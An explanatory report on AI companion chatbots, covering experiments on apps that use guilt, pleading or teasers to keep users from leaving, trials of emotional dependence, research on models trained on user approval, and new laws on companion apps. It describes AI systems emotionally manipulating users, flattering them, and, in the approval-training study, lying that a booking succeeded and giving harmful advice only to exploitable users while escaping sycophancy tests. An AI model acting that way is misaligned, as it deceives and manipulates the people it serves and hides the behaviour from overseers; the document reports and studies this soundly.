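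Researchers tested six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and two people classified the app's replies to the goodbye, 200 for each app. Across five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user, such as guilt or ignoring the goodbye. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used these tactics. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a declared social purpose.

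The difference shows that companies can avoid such replies, but not that the other companies planned them. Many of these apps host invented characters, and a model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce a dramatic farewell without being instructed to.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and got one of six replies at random. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies from an imaginary company's app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows results from both experiments.

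| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
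| Pleads that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than a plain goodbye did. Curiosity explained the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages for all of the tactics. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the effect. Of 250 people who kept writing, about three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and many were being polite.

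The last column matters most for the market argument. Customers seem ready to punish an app whose chatbot grabs or pleads. A few participants in the first experiment did so unprompted, complaining on Reddit that the chatbot was "clingy" and "possessive". Hayek was counting on this kind of example from fellow consumers. But the hint held people longest and didn't raise their intention to quit. Readers rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but evidently not by enough to put them off. Competition among apps might therefore eliminate the crude tactics and keep the most effective one.

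This is strong evidence about how people behave over a minute and a half. The researchers ended the chat at a set time, rather than when the user wanted to leave, and the intention to quit is a reaction to one imagined message. Nobody followed people through weeks of such farewells, which might lose their effect. The experiments also show an app exploiting a momentary weakness, which is different from creating a lasting want.

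### What a month of use does

The best-known trial of longer use is by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). For four weeks, 981 people used ChatGPT, exchanging more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

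The randomized part of the trial found no significant effect of any of these conditions. People who used an engaging voice didn't become detectably more dependent than people who used plain text. Since everyone used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether using it is better or worse than not using it.

The result people usually quote is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. This is a correlation. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already getting lonelier may have turned to the chatbot, and the study's design can't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab acknowledge this in their joint account, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, which also reports a parallel analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. Emotional engagement was rare in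 those interactions and concentrated in a small group of users, so an average over all users could easily hide an effect on that group.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) later tested the dependence effect more directly, in trials with 3,534 participants in total. Researchers adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but over four weeks the appeal declined while signs of attachment and the intention to seek AI companionship grew. The month of use did not discernibly benefit their psychological or social health.

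Because the researchers controlled how the model behaved, this is better evidence than a correlation that a product can make people want it more while they enjoy it less. It doesn't refute Becker and Murphy, whose addict also enjoys each dose less and wants it more. But their addict expects a benefit over time, and these trials didn't find one, though four weeks may be too short to detect either benefit or harm. The version that users found most appealing and grew most attached to was also only moderately relationship-seeking, so tuning a model on users' reactions wouldn't necessarily produce the most relationship-seeking one.

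People might benefit more from talking to other people than to chatbots. Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk and colleagues (2026) compared a highly supportive chatbot with a randomly chosen fellow student as a daily texting partner for students new to college. 404 Media reports that only texting with the human had a significant effect on loneliness. A lonely student who settles for the chatbot because it is always available may be like Elster's fox, except that human company was within the student's reach.

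### Training a model on users' approval

A model can learn to produce a clingy farewell without anyone scripting it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small open models to win approval from users simulated by other AI models. The models had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, a booking assistant was telling users that their trip was booked when its booking tool had failed, because admitting the error earned bad ratings. Another assistant encouraged harmful plans when users wanted encouragement.

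In the most troubling version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognize them from hints about their character and gave bad advice only to them. Someone who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with these users, and scores on standard sycophancy tests barely changed. Using another model to screen out harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but the booking assistant went from lying to users to more subtly talking them out of the trip.

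The researchers ran all of this in a simulation they built to include exploitable users, and they call part of the setup unrealistic. The results show what training on approval can do if some real users react this way, but not how many users do.

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 later showed, among real users, that thumbs-up data could help push a product toward flattery, although the model flattered everyone rather than a targeted few. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Anthropic, searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or script personal decisions. These cases are closer to the dependence effect than general flattery is. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one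 conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more thumbs-up than average, so a company that trained on these ratings without correction would reward the wrong conversations. The data can't show that Claude had learned to seek out such users. Sharma and colleagues also allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to hand decisions to others, which some people would endorse.

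Some users sent relatives or partners messages that Claude had written and soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most users who came to believe a conspiracy theory with Claude's support expressed no regret. If a product has changed a person's beliefs, their satisfaction is no longer an independent check on whether it serves them well.

### Rules for companion chatbots

Lawmakers have acted mainly on self-harm and on children. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they aren't talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar procedure for suicidal users and a notice that the companion is artificial wherever someone might mistake it for a person. Companies must also remind users they know to be minors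 to take a break at least every three hours. People injured by a violation of the California law can sue.

Neither law would stop an app from hinting to an adult that it has one more thing to say. An earlier draft of the California bill came closer by banning unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed the ban before the bill passed.

Other rules cover what happens when a user tries to leave. Washington State passed a law in 2026, due to take effect in January 2027, that restricts manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, including simulated distress when they try to leave. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 also covered adults. Under the draft, a companion service would have to stop promptly when the user asked to leave, and could not make addiction a design goal. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative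 techniques more generally, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and keeping someone chatting for an extra 82 seconds probably would not meet that standard.

One objection is that adults are entitled to choose such products. Regulators don't stop people from staying up late with a novel or falling for unsuitable partners. Some users say a companion helped them through depression, as GPT-4o's defenders did when OpenAI withdrew it. A legislator who has never been lonely in that way is badly placed to say that their attachment isn't real or isn't worth having. Some people may even want a companion that acts upset when they leave, much as others enjoy sad films.

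This is a good reason not to ban AI companions for adults. It is a much weaker objection to a rule about goodbyes, because a user who has just said she is leaving has also made a choice, and the rule protects that choice. A law could also let adults who enjoy dramatic farewells turn them on.
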